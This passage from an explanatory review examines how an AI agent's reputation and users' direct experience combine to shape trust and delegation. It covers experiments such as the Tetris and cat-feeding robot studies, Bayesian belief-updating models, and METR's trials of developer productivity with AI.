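The actual analysis may have been more sensitive than this, because accounting for the agent's performance can reduce unexplained variation, and an average over many turns measures a person's willingness to delegate more precisely than one turn. But it would be less sensitive to an effect that occurred only with some agents. If reputation still mattered only when the agent played badly, for example, the relevant comparison would have about 63 people in each group and 80% power only for differences of about 0.5 standard deviations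 or more.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must decide what size would matter and show that their confidence interval excludes effects that large. With 126 people in each group, even an observed difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.25 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

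### A feeding robot with good and bad reviews

An earlier experiment by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), reported in *The Development of Overtrust*, resembles the Tetris one and shows how misleading the label "not significant" can be. They asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day participants chose between a day trip, shown as jungle pictures and facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and participants who chose the day trip on all three of those days lost the cat.

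Before leaving, participants read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews and watched a short video of the robot either preparing food successfully or failing to. Trust before the trip averaged 5.3 out of 10 after good reviews and 4.7 after bad ones. The video's effect was about five times as large, with averages of 6.5 after a success and 3.5 after a failure.

Over the first three weeks, average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8, and the ratings of people who had read good reviews no longer differed significantly from those of people who had read bad ones. So far this resembles the Tetris result. But Ullrich and colleagues gave everyone the same robot, so they could compare experience with reputation only by watching trust change over time. Unlike Becker and colleagues, they did not pair a good reputation with bad performance.

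After the failures, reputation again had a significant effect, but in the opposite direction. People who had read good reviews now gave the robot 2.98 on average, while people who had read bad ones gave it 3.87. The first group may have felt more let down, although they had also seen three weeks of perfect feeding by then. The positive difference at the start and the negative one at the end largely cancel out when the five ratings are averaged, and Ullrich and colleagues found no significant overall effect of reputation on trust.

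So people may keep an agent's reputation in mind even when it has no visible effect on their ratings, and it may affect how they react when the agent starts to fail. An experiment in which the agent plays equally well throughout would not show this. If the Tetris agents had suddenly become better or worse near the end, their reputations might have mattered again.

Ullrich and colleagues also report that reputation had no significant effect on how often people checked on the cat. Their test gave F(1,106) = 3.84, or a p-value of about 0.053, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect of the reviews on trust before the trip narrowly passed it, with F = 4.11. By a rough conversion, the differences were 0.37 standard deviations for checking and 0.39 for trust. These effects are too similar to support the conclusion that reviews affected people's initial trust but not their behaviour.

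The 0.37 estimate is also very uncertain. With 110 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.75, so the reviews might have had almost no effect on checking or a fairly large one. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with a real cat.

### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Tetris experiment. Some researchers have tested whether a description still affects people after they use a system, but mostly by describing the same system in different ways.

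In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse. In one round they had no support. In another they read that predictive AI would correct their movements, and in a third that AI would adjust the mouse using signals from a sensor on their wrist. Both kinds of AI were fictitious. Students expected to perform better with either one, but their speed, their accuracy and their ratings afterwards of the workload and the mouse's usability did not differ significantly between the three rounds.

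This looks like an override, but the change in questions may also explain it. Beforehand, students predicted how well they would do with each version of the mouse compared with the others, which probably encouraged them to give different answers. After each round, they rated that round. Some may still have believed that the AI helped them, even if they found the clicking just as tiring. Von Felten and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed small ones.

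*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports the opposite result with another sham system.

Participants in that 2022 experiment expected to do better when they believed an adaptive AI was helping them. After they used the system, their average expectations fell from 4.29 to 2.95, but the difference between expectations with and without the supposed AI seemed to persist. The size of that difference did not change significantly (p = 0.837), but this result needs the same caution as the missing effect of reputation in Tetris, because the difference may have shrunk slightly without the experiment detecting it.

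In both experiments, the system worked the same way whatever people had read about it. Users therefore never saw the AI version do clearly worse than the ordinary one, as they would have if someone had praised a bad Tetris agent. A description that still influences people after this kind of experience might stop influencing them after a run of obvious mistakes.

Webb (2026), in *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, registered a plan for a larger experiment on whether a bank's reputation acts as a "trust buffer" that protects confidence in its advice after errors. In the experiment, 600 Australian adults would choose credit cards, and half would get feedback in the name of either a bank adviser or an AI adviser. They would then decide whether to accept a recommendation from the same adviser. But the feedback is about the participants' own choices, telling them they saved $31 or could have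 saved it. Bad feedback would therefore reveal the participant's mistake, not the adviser's, so the experiment could not show directly whether a good reputation protects an agent that people have seen fail.

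## How prior belief and experience combine

A standard model from probability theory treats a first belief as a number of imagined outcomes and adds the real ones to them. How much the bookkeeper's first ten invoices should change her mind about the agent therefore depends on how many invoices her colleagues' praise counts as. The model covers her belief about the agent's accuracy rather than her whole attitude to it, but *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes such beliefs as a particularly important part of trust.

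### Counting a first belief in outcomes

Suppose the agent gets each invoice right with a fixed probability r, independently of the others. The bookkeeper doesn't know r but finds some values more plausible than others. A *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe her opinion. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and its height at r is proportional to

r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b set the curve's shape. Its average is a/(a+b), and for a given average it gets narrower as a+b grows.

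Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies the height of the curve at each r by the probability of what she saw if that r were true. A success has probability r and a failure has probability 1−r, so c successes and f failures in a particular order have probability r^c × (1−r)^f. The product is

r^(a+c−1) × (1−r)^(b+f−1)

This is another Beta curve, with a+c in place of a and b+f in place of b. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so the original a and b act like successes and failures she saw before she started.

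The total a+b is her *prior weight*, n0, the number of observed outcomes that her initial belief is worth. If p0 is the initial belief itself, a/(a+b), then the average of the new curve is

new belief = (n0 × p0 + c) / (n0 + c + f)

Researchers call this the Beta-Bernoulli model, because a Bernoulli trial is an event that either succeeds or fails. If the bookkeeper expects 90% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of 10 invoices, her expectation counts as nine right and one wrong. She saw eight right and two wrong, so her updated belief is (9 + 8)/20, or 85%. If she had given her expectation the weight of 90 invoices, her updated belief would be (81 + 8)/100, or 89%.

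The formula does not set the value of n0. She should give her colleagues' praise of the agent a lot of weight if they checked five hundred similar invoices first, but little if they were repeating the maker's brochure.

### How quickly a reputation fades

If t is the total number of outcomes, c + f, the formula becomes a weighted average of the first belief and the observed success rate:

new belief = n0/(n0+t) × p0 + t/(n0+t) × c/t

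Suppose two people have the same n0 and see the same outcomes, but one heard good things about the agent and the other heard bad things. The second term is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one belief from the other, leaving n0/(n0+t) times the original gap. The gap shrinks to half its original size after n0 outcomes and to a tenth after 9n0.

For example, suppose the two reputations lead people to expect accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent then gets 5 out of 10 right:

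| | After good reputation | After bad reputation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outcomes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After 10 outcomes, n0 = 2 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| After 10 outcomes, n0 = 20 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If both people are right 70% of the time on their own and n0 = 20, only the one who heard good things should still delegate to this agent. With n0 = 2, neither should, so the reputation would no longer affect the decision, even though their estimates would still differ by 0.10.

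The formula also gives the size of each person's change in belief, which is t/(n0+t) times the difference between the observed success rate and p0. With n0 = 20 and ten outcomes, people move a third of the way from their first belief to the observed rate. If the agent gets 9 out of 10 right, someone who expected 0.9 doesn't move, while someone who expected 0.3 moves up by 0.2.

However much weight people give their prior belief, this can explain why Becker and colleagues found larger changes in trust when the Tetris agent's reputation and performance conflicted. To show that surprise itself mattered, a researcher would have to find that people moved a larger fraction of the way from their prior belief toward the performance they observed when the conflict was greater.

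Under this model, if two people have the same prior weight n0 and see the same outcomes, the one who heard better things can never end up with the lower belief. Trust did reverse in this way after the feeding robot failed in the safari experiment, so something else must explain it, such as disappointment or a different prior weight in the two groups.

If experience overrides reputation immediately, n0 must be very small. For a single outcome to shrink the gap to a fifth of its size, n0 can be at most 0.25, so the reputation counts for no more than a quarter of one observation. A person with an n0 of 0.25 who expected 0.9 would drop to 0.18 after one failure, which seems too volatile to be plausible for most people.

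The final Tetris questionnaire puts a much looser limit on n0. If participants saw the agent make fifty moves, any n0 up to 12.5 would shrink the gap to a fifth or less by the end. Only the lack of an effect on delegation suggests a smaller n0, and only if the effect was already absent in the first few turns. A Tetris move may also tell a player more than a single success or failure does, since she can see how badly a piece fits. If she learns as much from one move as from three successes or failures, reputation will fade three times as fast for the same n0.

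Override could also happen because people give recent outcomes too much weight. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, only the totals matter, so five failures followed by five successes lead to the same belief as five successes followed by five failures. Strickland and colleagues point out that such a model cannot produce recency effects, in which the latest outcomes count for more. They cite experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students judged an automated aid's reliability after every ship it classified, and the aid's latest performance strongly affected their judgments.

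The *delta rule* is a common alternative that gives recent outcomes more weight. After each outcome, a person moves her belief a fixed fraction g of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The gap in belief created by two different reputations then shrinks to (1−g)^t of its original size after t outcomes. If g is 0.2, about 11% of the gap remains after 10 outcomes and almost nothing after 50. In the Beta-Bernoulli model with n0 = 2, 17% remains after 10 outcomes and 4% after 50. Because g stays fixed under the delta rule, the effect of a reputation eventually fades, however firmly the person first believed it.

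### Different weights for success and failure

The basic model gives a success and a failure the same weight. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) lets the weights differ. A success adds ws to a, a failure adds wf to b, and predicted trust is a/(a+b). The Beta curve in this model describes the trust rating a person will give, whereas in the basic model it describes her uncertainty about the robot's accuracy. The model covers one person and one robot, so it leaves out trust passed between teammates.

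Only the ratios between the four numbers affect predicted trust. Guo and Yang use ws = 20 and wf = 50 in an illustration. If a and b add up to 100 at the start, the initial belief has the same weight as five successes or two failures. When two people start with different reputations for the robot but the same total, the gap in their predicted trust shrinks to 100/(100 + 20c + 50f) of its original size after c successes and f failures. Ten successes leave a third of the gap, and ten failures leave a sixth. The effect of a good or bad reputation therefore shrinks faster when the robot does badly.

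After a very large number of outcomes, the starting values no longer matter and trust settles at

r × ws / (r × ws + (1−r) × wf)

If the two weights are equal, this is r, the robot's reliability. With weights of 20 and 50, trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that is right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. If a trust rating of 0.78 means that the person expects the robot to be right 78% of the time, she will undertrust the first robot however long she works with it. So trust can still be poorly calibrated after reputation stops affecting it.

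Researchers can easily infer by mistake that people weight failures more heavily than successes. Even in the basic model, which weights both equally, a failure lowers a belief of 0.9 nine times as much as a success raises it, because the failure is nine times as far from what the person expected. Researchers therefore have to account for the starting belief before concluding that failures get extra weight.

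Guo and Yang fitted the model to ratings from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Participants steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' images for threats, while an automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable warned them of danger. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the best-fitting wf was larger than ws, and they tended to start with a positive attitude to the drones.

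To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the detector's record, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two existing models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the detector's record, not the person's behaviour. They attribute their model's advantage partly to its giving each outcome less weight as experience accumulates. Most participants' trust varied at first and then stabilised, whereas the other two models apply the same rule for changing trust throughout.

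This is good evidence that a person's trust can be predicted, but weaker evidence about how people combine reputation with experience. The experiment did not vary how the drones were described to participants, so the starting values of a and b reflect whatever attitudes participants brought with them. The model's accuracy also depended partly on regular ratings. Its error was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. It would have been useful to compare the model with a simple prediction that trust stays at the person's last rating.

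The model's error also varied widely between people. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust the model predicted well; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Prediction error was one of the two measures used for sorting, so the label "Bayesian" mostly means that the model fitted those people well and doesn't show that they reasoned by Bayes' rule.

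### One assistant, three tasks

A stricter test measures each person's n0 before she sees any outcomes, so that the model can predict how far her belief should move. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured it this way in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 240 US adults online, and each did ten trials of each of three tasks with the same AI assistant, for 7,200 trials in all. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatically correct, planned one-day trips and answered everyday-knowledge questions about pictures. The assistant followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Task order varied so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

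On every trial, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw both the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had not delegated, so everyone got the same amount of evidence. At work, people who stop using an agent often stop finding out how good it is.

Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right on the next trial. They also said what their estimate would become if it got that trial right and if it got it wrong. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, where p0 is the starting belief and n0 is the weight of that belief measured in trials, one success moves belief to (n0 × p0 + 1)/(n0 + 1) and one failure moves it to (n0 × p0)/(n0 + 1). These differ by 1/(n0 + 1), so the gap between the two hypothetical estimates determines n0. For someone who starts at 60% and would move to 68% or 48%, the gap is 0.20 and n0 is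 4.

Not everyone's answers fit the model. Suppose someone starts at 60% and would move to 65% after a success but 40% after a failure. Judging by her response to success, her first belief is worth seven outcomes, but judging by her response to failure, it is worth only two. If neither outcome would change her mind, n0 is infinite, and if a success would lower her opinion of the assistant, there is no valid n0. Biswas and colleagues used several rules for excluding bad answers, and the strictest left 3,430 changes in belief to analyse, fewer than half of the total.

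They then compared each actual change with the one the model prescribed. In the model, outcome number t moves belief by (outcome − current belief)/(n0 + t), where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The person with n0 = 4 who starts at 60% should drop 12 points after a first failure. If participants had followed the model exactly, the slope of actual changes against prescribed changes would have been 1. It was 0.52 under the strictest rule and between 0.47 and 0.49 under the others, so a prescribed drop of 12 points corresponded to an actual drop of about 6.

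Biswas and colleagues call this conservative updating: changing a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. However, Bayes' rule allows for a strong first belief, and someone who holds one (a large n0) should update slowly. Participants were conservative only relative to their own forecasts of how they would react. They may have underused the evidence, or their forecasts may have overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

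The formula can't distinguish doubling n0 from counting every outcome as half an outcome, because both give the same result, (n0 × p0 + c/2)/(n0 + t/2). In either case, people's first beliefs lasted longer than their own answers implied.

This makes a quick override harder to explain. In the earlier example, with reputations of 0.9 and 0.3, n0 = 2, and 5 successes in 10, people who make only half of each prescribed change end at 0.73 and 0.38. The gap is then 0.35 rather than 0.10. However, Biswas and colleagues did not vary the assistant's reputation, and people might abandon something they have just read more readily than an opinion of AI they have held for years.

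### Where the first belief came from

Participants' first beliefs depended partly on their general attitude to automation. Each extra point on a 5-point scale of propensity to trust went with a first belief 8.4 points higher on the 100-point scale, so two people who differed by two points on the trust scale would start about 17 points apart. With n0 = 4, this gap would shrink to about 5 points after ten outcomes. People who knew more about AI also started slightly higher.

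The previous task seemed to matter too. People who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, since the assistant's accuracy on one task had nothing to do with its accuracy on another. But participants didn't know that. An agent that is good at one thing is often good at others, and someone who believes this should carry over some of her opinion.

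The estimate of 3 to 4 points may also be too high. A person who thinks well of AI will give high numbers at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task taught her nothing about the second. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, 0.4 of every 10 points of belief carried over, which was not statistically significant.

However, that comparison is biased in the other direction because it uses only two new tasks per person. If a participant happens to start her second task with an unusually high belief, she will probably finish it with a high belief too. Her starting belief in the third task will then tend to look low compared with her starting belief in the second, while the belief she carried into the third task looks high. This makes any real carry-over look smaller than it is.

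Biswas and colleagues got better evidence by using the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of people's beliefs about it. Participants who had just done the 90% task started the next one about 5 points higher than those who had just done the 30% task. A person's general optimism can't explain this difference, because the order of the tasks was random. However, grammar was always the 30% task, so something else about grammar may have lowered expectations.

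### From belief to delegation

Participants delegated more when they believed the assistant was more accurate. Each 10-point increase in believed accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2, so someone with an even chance of delegating would have about a 55% chance after a 10-point increase and about a 67% chance after a 40-point one. The relationship was strongest for grammar and weakest for pictures, where people already delegated often.

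This slope is gentle. A person who compared the assistant's accuracy with her own would switch from never delegating to always delegating as soon as she believed the assistant was more accurate. But participants varied in their confidence in themselves and in the point at which they should have switched, which flattens the average curve.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI drive delegation more than self-confidence does, but their figures support only a small difference. In a statistical model that included both, going from the bottom to the top of the scale changed the log-odds of delegating by 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for confidence. Each figure has a standard error of more than 0.3, so the two could easily be equally important. We should also expect equal and opposite effects if people compare the assistant with themselves. The experiment did not assign beliefs at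 random, so some other characteristic of the participants could have raised both belief and delegation. Propensity to trust predicted delegation even after Biswas and colleagues accounted for people's beliefs about accuracy.

### Beliefs that did not move

A slope of one half could mean that everyone updates their belief half as much as they should, or that some people update fully and others not at all. In August 2026 the same researchers returned to the data to find out which. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) report that 67.3% of the answers participants gave after seeing an outcome were identical to their previous answers, and about another 9% differed by less than five points.

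Among the answers that changed, the slope was 0.949, compared with 0.494 for all answers. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from this that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all, because people selected the sample of changed answers by deciding when to move the slider.

Looking only at trials where a participant's answer changed can make a slow learner seem to overreact. Suppose the assistant is right five times in a row and each success should raise a participant's belief by 4 points. She learns at half that rate, so her belief rises by 2 points each time. She doesn't bother to report such small changes, but after the fifth success she moves the slider up by 10. Over the five trials she has moved 10 points instead of 20, half as far as she should have. On the one trial where her answer changed, she moved 10 points instead of 4, which is 2.5 times as far as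 she should have. A mixture of people like her and people who respond weakly could easily produce a slope near 1 even if nobody is close to Bayesian.

Participants were also more likely to change their answers when the outcome was further from what they had expected, so outcomes that called for a large response are overrepresented among the changed answers. This explains why the overall slope is as high as it is. If the third of answers that changed had been chosen at random, a slope of 0.949 among them would have produced an overall slope of only about 0.31.

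We also can't tell why an answer didn't change. The participant may have learned nothing, rounded her belief to the nearest ten, or got tired of the question. A perfect Bayesian with n0 = 10 and a belief of 70% after five outcomes would raise that belief by only about 2 points after another success, and many people wouldn't move the slider for so small a change.

If people updated perfectly and didn't round, only about 5% of answers would stay unchanged, far fewer than observed. A model in which people round their answers and can give outcomes less than full weight produced 67% unchanged answers, almost exactly the observed share. But Biswas and colleagues fitted how much people rounded and how much weight they gave the evidence separately to each set of ten answers, which gave the model a lot of freedom to match them.

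Strickland and colleagues describe another possibility, a model by Gallistel and colleagues in which people keep a belief until the evidence convinces them it is wrong, then change it all at once. They add that these sudden changes may be an artefact of experiments in which changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it. The same problem could arise whenever people have to give the same kind of answer thirty times.

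Some participants never changed their answers in all thirty trials, even though those answers differed from the assistant's true accuracy by 29.5 points on average. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points at the start to 21.1 at the end. The participants who never changed their answers saw outcomes that were no less surprising than those the others saw. Their answers may not have reflected what they privately thought.

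Biswas and colleagues also compared 13 models of how a series of ten answers might develop. "No change at all" fitted best in 35.5% of the 656 series they could classify, and a model with different responses to good and bad news fitted best in 26.1%. The ordinary Beta-Bernoulli model fitted best in only six series (0.9%). Their method favours simple models, which helps "no change", but the Beta-Bernoulli model was equally simple because it had no parameters left to fit once n0 was known. Its poor fit is further evidence against near-Bayesian updating, although a wrong n0 would also have made it fit badly.

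These classifications are not reliable enough to sort individuals. Biswas and colleagues simulated series of ten answers from known models and tried to identify which model had produced each series. They succeeded only 60% of the time for the "no change" model and less than 20% of the time for several others.

The effect of reputation on trust would fade differently if some people revised their beliefs and others didn't. Suppose a third of people never revise their first belief and the rest follow the Beta-Bernoulli model with n0 = 2. After ten outcomes, the average gap in trust between reputations of 0.9 and 0.3 would be 0.27, the same as if everyone had n0 = 8. After fifty outcomes, the gap would still be 0.22 in the mixed group, but only 0.08 if everyone had n0 = 8. Measuring average trust only once, after a short period of use, could not distinguish the two groups.

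## When reputation survives experience

The bookkeeper learned something from her first ten invoices because she could tell which ones were wrong and knew that the agent had assigned them. The calculation of her updated belief also depended on her counting each result the same way, whatever her colleagues had told her. If one of these conditions fails, she can work with the agent for months and still believe roughly what she heard at the start. Even when they all hold, she may have seen too few outcomes to correct a false reputation.

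### Errors that people don't see

People often check an agent's answer by comparing it with their own. This works on easy cases, but on hard ones they may miss an error or see one where there is none. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested how this affects people's estimates of an agent's accuracy. Each of their 225 participants saw the output of one of five made-up classifiers, which sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket.

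Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time and differed only in which sentences they got wrong. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for pockets and a hood. Another made them on difficult sentences, and the third on sentences that nobody could sort, such as a plan to buy a cheap new one. The harder the sentences a classifier got wrong, the more accurate participants thought it was.

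Participants may have missed the mistakes on hard sentences, as Papenmeier and colleagues expected, or noticed them and made allowances. The other two classifiers were right every time, but participants thought the one that sorted both easy and hard sentences was less accurate than the one that sorted only easy ones. Making allowances can't explain that difference, so participants must have doubted some of the right answers.

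The bookkeeper has the most to gain from the agent on invoices she finds difficult, but those are also the ones she is worst at checking. If she notices only half of its errors, an agent that is right 80% of the time will look 90% accurate to her. If her colleagues had already told her it was 90% accurate, more experience will only make her more confident in that figure.

### Stated accuracy after feedback

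In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 participants on Mechanical Turk predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again after each of 40 real speed dates. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier data, while others had read no figure. The model made the same 40 predictions for everyone. Participants did not learn how many predictions they and the model had got right until after 20 dates, when the model's score was 80% for everyone.

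Until then, participants had no results to compare with the stated accuracy. Those who had read 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's prediction more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. After the feedback, stated accuracy still had an effect, but a smaller one. The share of variation it explained fell from 6.1% to 1.4% for how often people switched, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for self-reported trust.

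These shares exaggerate the decline because they depend on the square of the differences between groups. If other variation between people stayed about the same, the differences shrank to roughly 47% of their earlier size for switching and 40% for self-reported trust. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, 20 outcomes shrink differences by that much when the prior weight is between about 13 and 18. This estimate is crude, since neither switching nor a trust rating is a belief about accuracy, but it is far above the prior weight of 0.25 that a nearly immediate override would require.

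The study's design probably helped the stated figure keep influencing participants. They saw the figure again beside every prediction, and they got the model's results as one total instead of seeing the particular dates it got wrong.

Perhaps the figure should not have lost even this much influence. Yin and colleagues had really tested the models on 500 people, so a participant who knew this and thought the new dates were similar should have given the figure the weight of 500 outcomes. Someone who started at 90% and then saw the model get 16 of 20 right would end at 89.6%. That score was not very surprising, since a model that is right 90% of the time does that badly or worse about 13% of the time. The test deserves less weight, though, if the model may be used on different cases. Yin and colleagues want designers to warn users about both problems, so that they neither overrate a test score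 nor reject an accurate model after a few bad results.

How much the stated accuracy still influenced people depended on how well the model performed. In a second experiment, 757 people read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, and then learned that it had scored either 55% or 100%. After a score of 100%, those who had read the higher figure still followed the model more. After a score of 55%, the groups did not differ significantly. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy mattered even after a score of 55%. The second experiment may have missed a remaining effect because its two stated accuracies were too close together, so its result does not establish that the low score overrode the stated accuracy.

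The feedback also told participants how well they had done themselves. In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often in the second half. This included people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%, which should have lowered their opinion of its accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, and Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared its score with their own. If so, people can find an agent less accurate than its reputation and still rely on it more, because they have also learned how badly they do the task.

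Everyone got the feedback, so tiredness might also explain why participants agreed with the model more later on. The second experiment gives some evidence against this. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate, seen it score 55% and scored even lower themselves did not follow it significantly more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues' explanation predicts that they would, so this result also shows the limits of that explanation.

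### False claims over several days

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, gave people much longer to find out that a claim was false. They told participants that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was always 75% reliable. Participants used it while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of people told it was 90% reliable did not differ significantly from its actual reliability. People told it was 60% reliable underestimated it throughout both experiments, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that low expectations have long-lasting effects.

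Both false claims were 15 points from the truth, so their effects should have faded equally fast if people gave them the same weight. Perhaps people take a warning more seriously than praise. But the result could also come from a general tendency to underestimate automation that makes mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes this tendency as common and connects it with the expectation that machines will be perfect.

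Suppose people give each failure one and a half times the weight of a success. Their estimates for an aid that is right 75% of the time will eventually settle at 67%, whatever they heard first. Someone who starts at 90% will pass the true value on the way down, while someone who starts at 60% will never reach it. In that case the low claim has no permanent effect, because people who heard the correct figure will also end up too low. To distinguish this weighting of failures from a lasting effect of the low claim, we need to compare the people who heard 60% with those who heard 75%, not just with the truth.

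The claims had little effect on how much people used the aid, even where their estimates of its accuracy differed. These results don't necessarily conflict, since someone with a second task may find an aid worth using whether she thinks it is right 65% or 75% of the time.

### Knowing what the agent contributed

A person can see that a job went well without knowing how much the agent helped, so her expectations may affect how much credit she gives it. *The attribution of success when using navigation aids* suggests that people's attitudes to automation may affect how they explain success and failure with a satellite navigation system. A driver who expects the system to work might credit it for a quick journey and blame the traffic for a slow one.

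METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers had badly misjudged what AI contributed to their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers as they completed 246 of their ordinary tasks on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. (This is a different Becker from the one who ran the Tetris experiment.) A simulated coin toss decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

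Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their estimate had moved by 4 points, though the measured effect was 43 points from their prediction.

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), so they were not generally bad at judging their own work. But a developer who finishes a task with AI sees only how long it took, and has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

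A developer could compare her average times with and without AI, but she would have too few tasks for this to help. Each developer did about seven tasks without AI and eight or nine with it, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. Even with all 246 tasks, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. With one developer's share, it would be about four times as wide, so she could not tell whether AI had cut her times by 20% or raised them by 20%. The developers therefore had little chance of learning from their own experience that they were wrong.

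They did see the AI fail in smaller ways. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour with it before solving the problem himself. But a developer can reject most suggestions and still think the good ones save more time than the bad ones waste. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which people could easily mistake for taking less time.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the developers' optimism came from AI's reputation, because Becker, Rush and colleagues did not vary what the developers heard about AI. Since 93% of the developers had used language models before, their expectations came partly from experience. Outside experts who were given a description of the trial were even more optimistic. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

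The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One held back tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026)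 reanalyzes the data and estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. So the developers' expectations may have had some basis, even if they were too high.

These refusals suggest how an agent's good reputation can keep people from testing it. Someone convinced that an agent helps her stops working without it, and then has no recent work of her own to compare it with. If the bookkeeper delegates every invoice for a year, she will only vaguely remember how long the work took her before.

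Researchers can still ask people for their impressions, which tend to be very favourable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of the work, the median gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times. The respondents were mostly different people from those in the trial, doing different work, so they could have been right.

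METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. This may be because they learned from the first trial that AI can make people feel faster than they are. METR leans towards this explanation, but also considers that they might be overcorrecting, or doing work where AI helps less.

### Expectations that change the result

The developers had judged a real tool, but participants in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) were led to believe in an AI that did not exist. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters they had seen. They did this 200 times with the supposed AI switched on and 200 times with it off. Electrodes on their fingers made it plausible that the AI was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress.

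Of the 64 people in the analysis, 33 had read that the AI made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was unreliable and risky. The other 31 had read that it improved performance and reduced stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it, and afterwards participants still thought it had helped them. In an online replication with 95 people, a negative description again did not lower expectations.

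The reputation Kloft and colleagues gave the AI seems to have mattered less than what participants already thought of AI in general. Participants may also have found the negative description hard to believe, since researchers rarely build a system to make people worse at something.

Their experience of the task could even have reinforced the mistake. Participants did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, and a statistical model of their decisions suggests that they took in information faster. If this improvement was real, participants who thought they had done better with the AI were wrong only about the cause. But the evidence for an improvement is limited. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, people who solved word puzzles with a sham AI rated their own performance higher, but their error rate did not change significantly.

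### Heavy priors and distorted evidence

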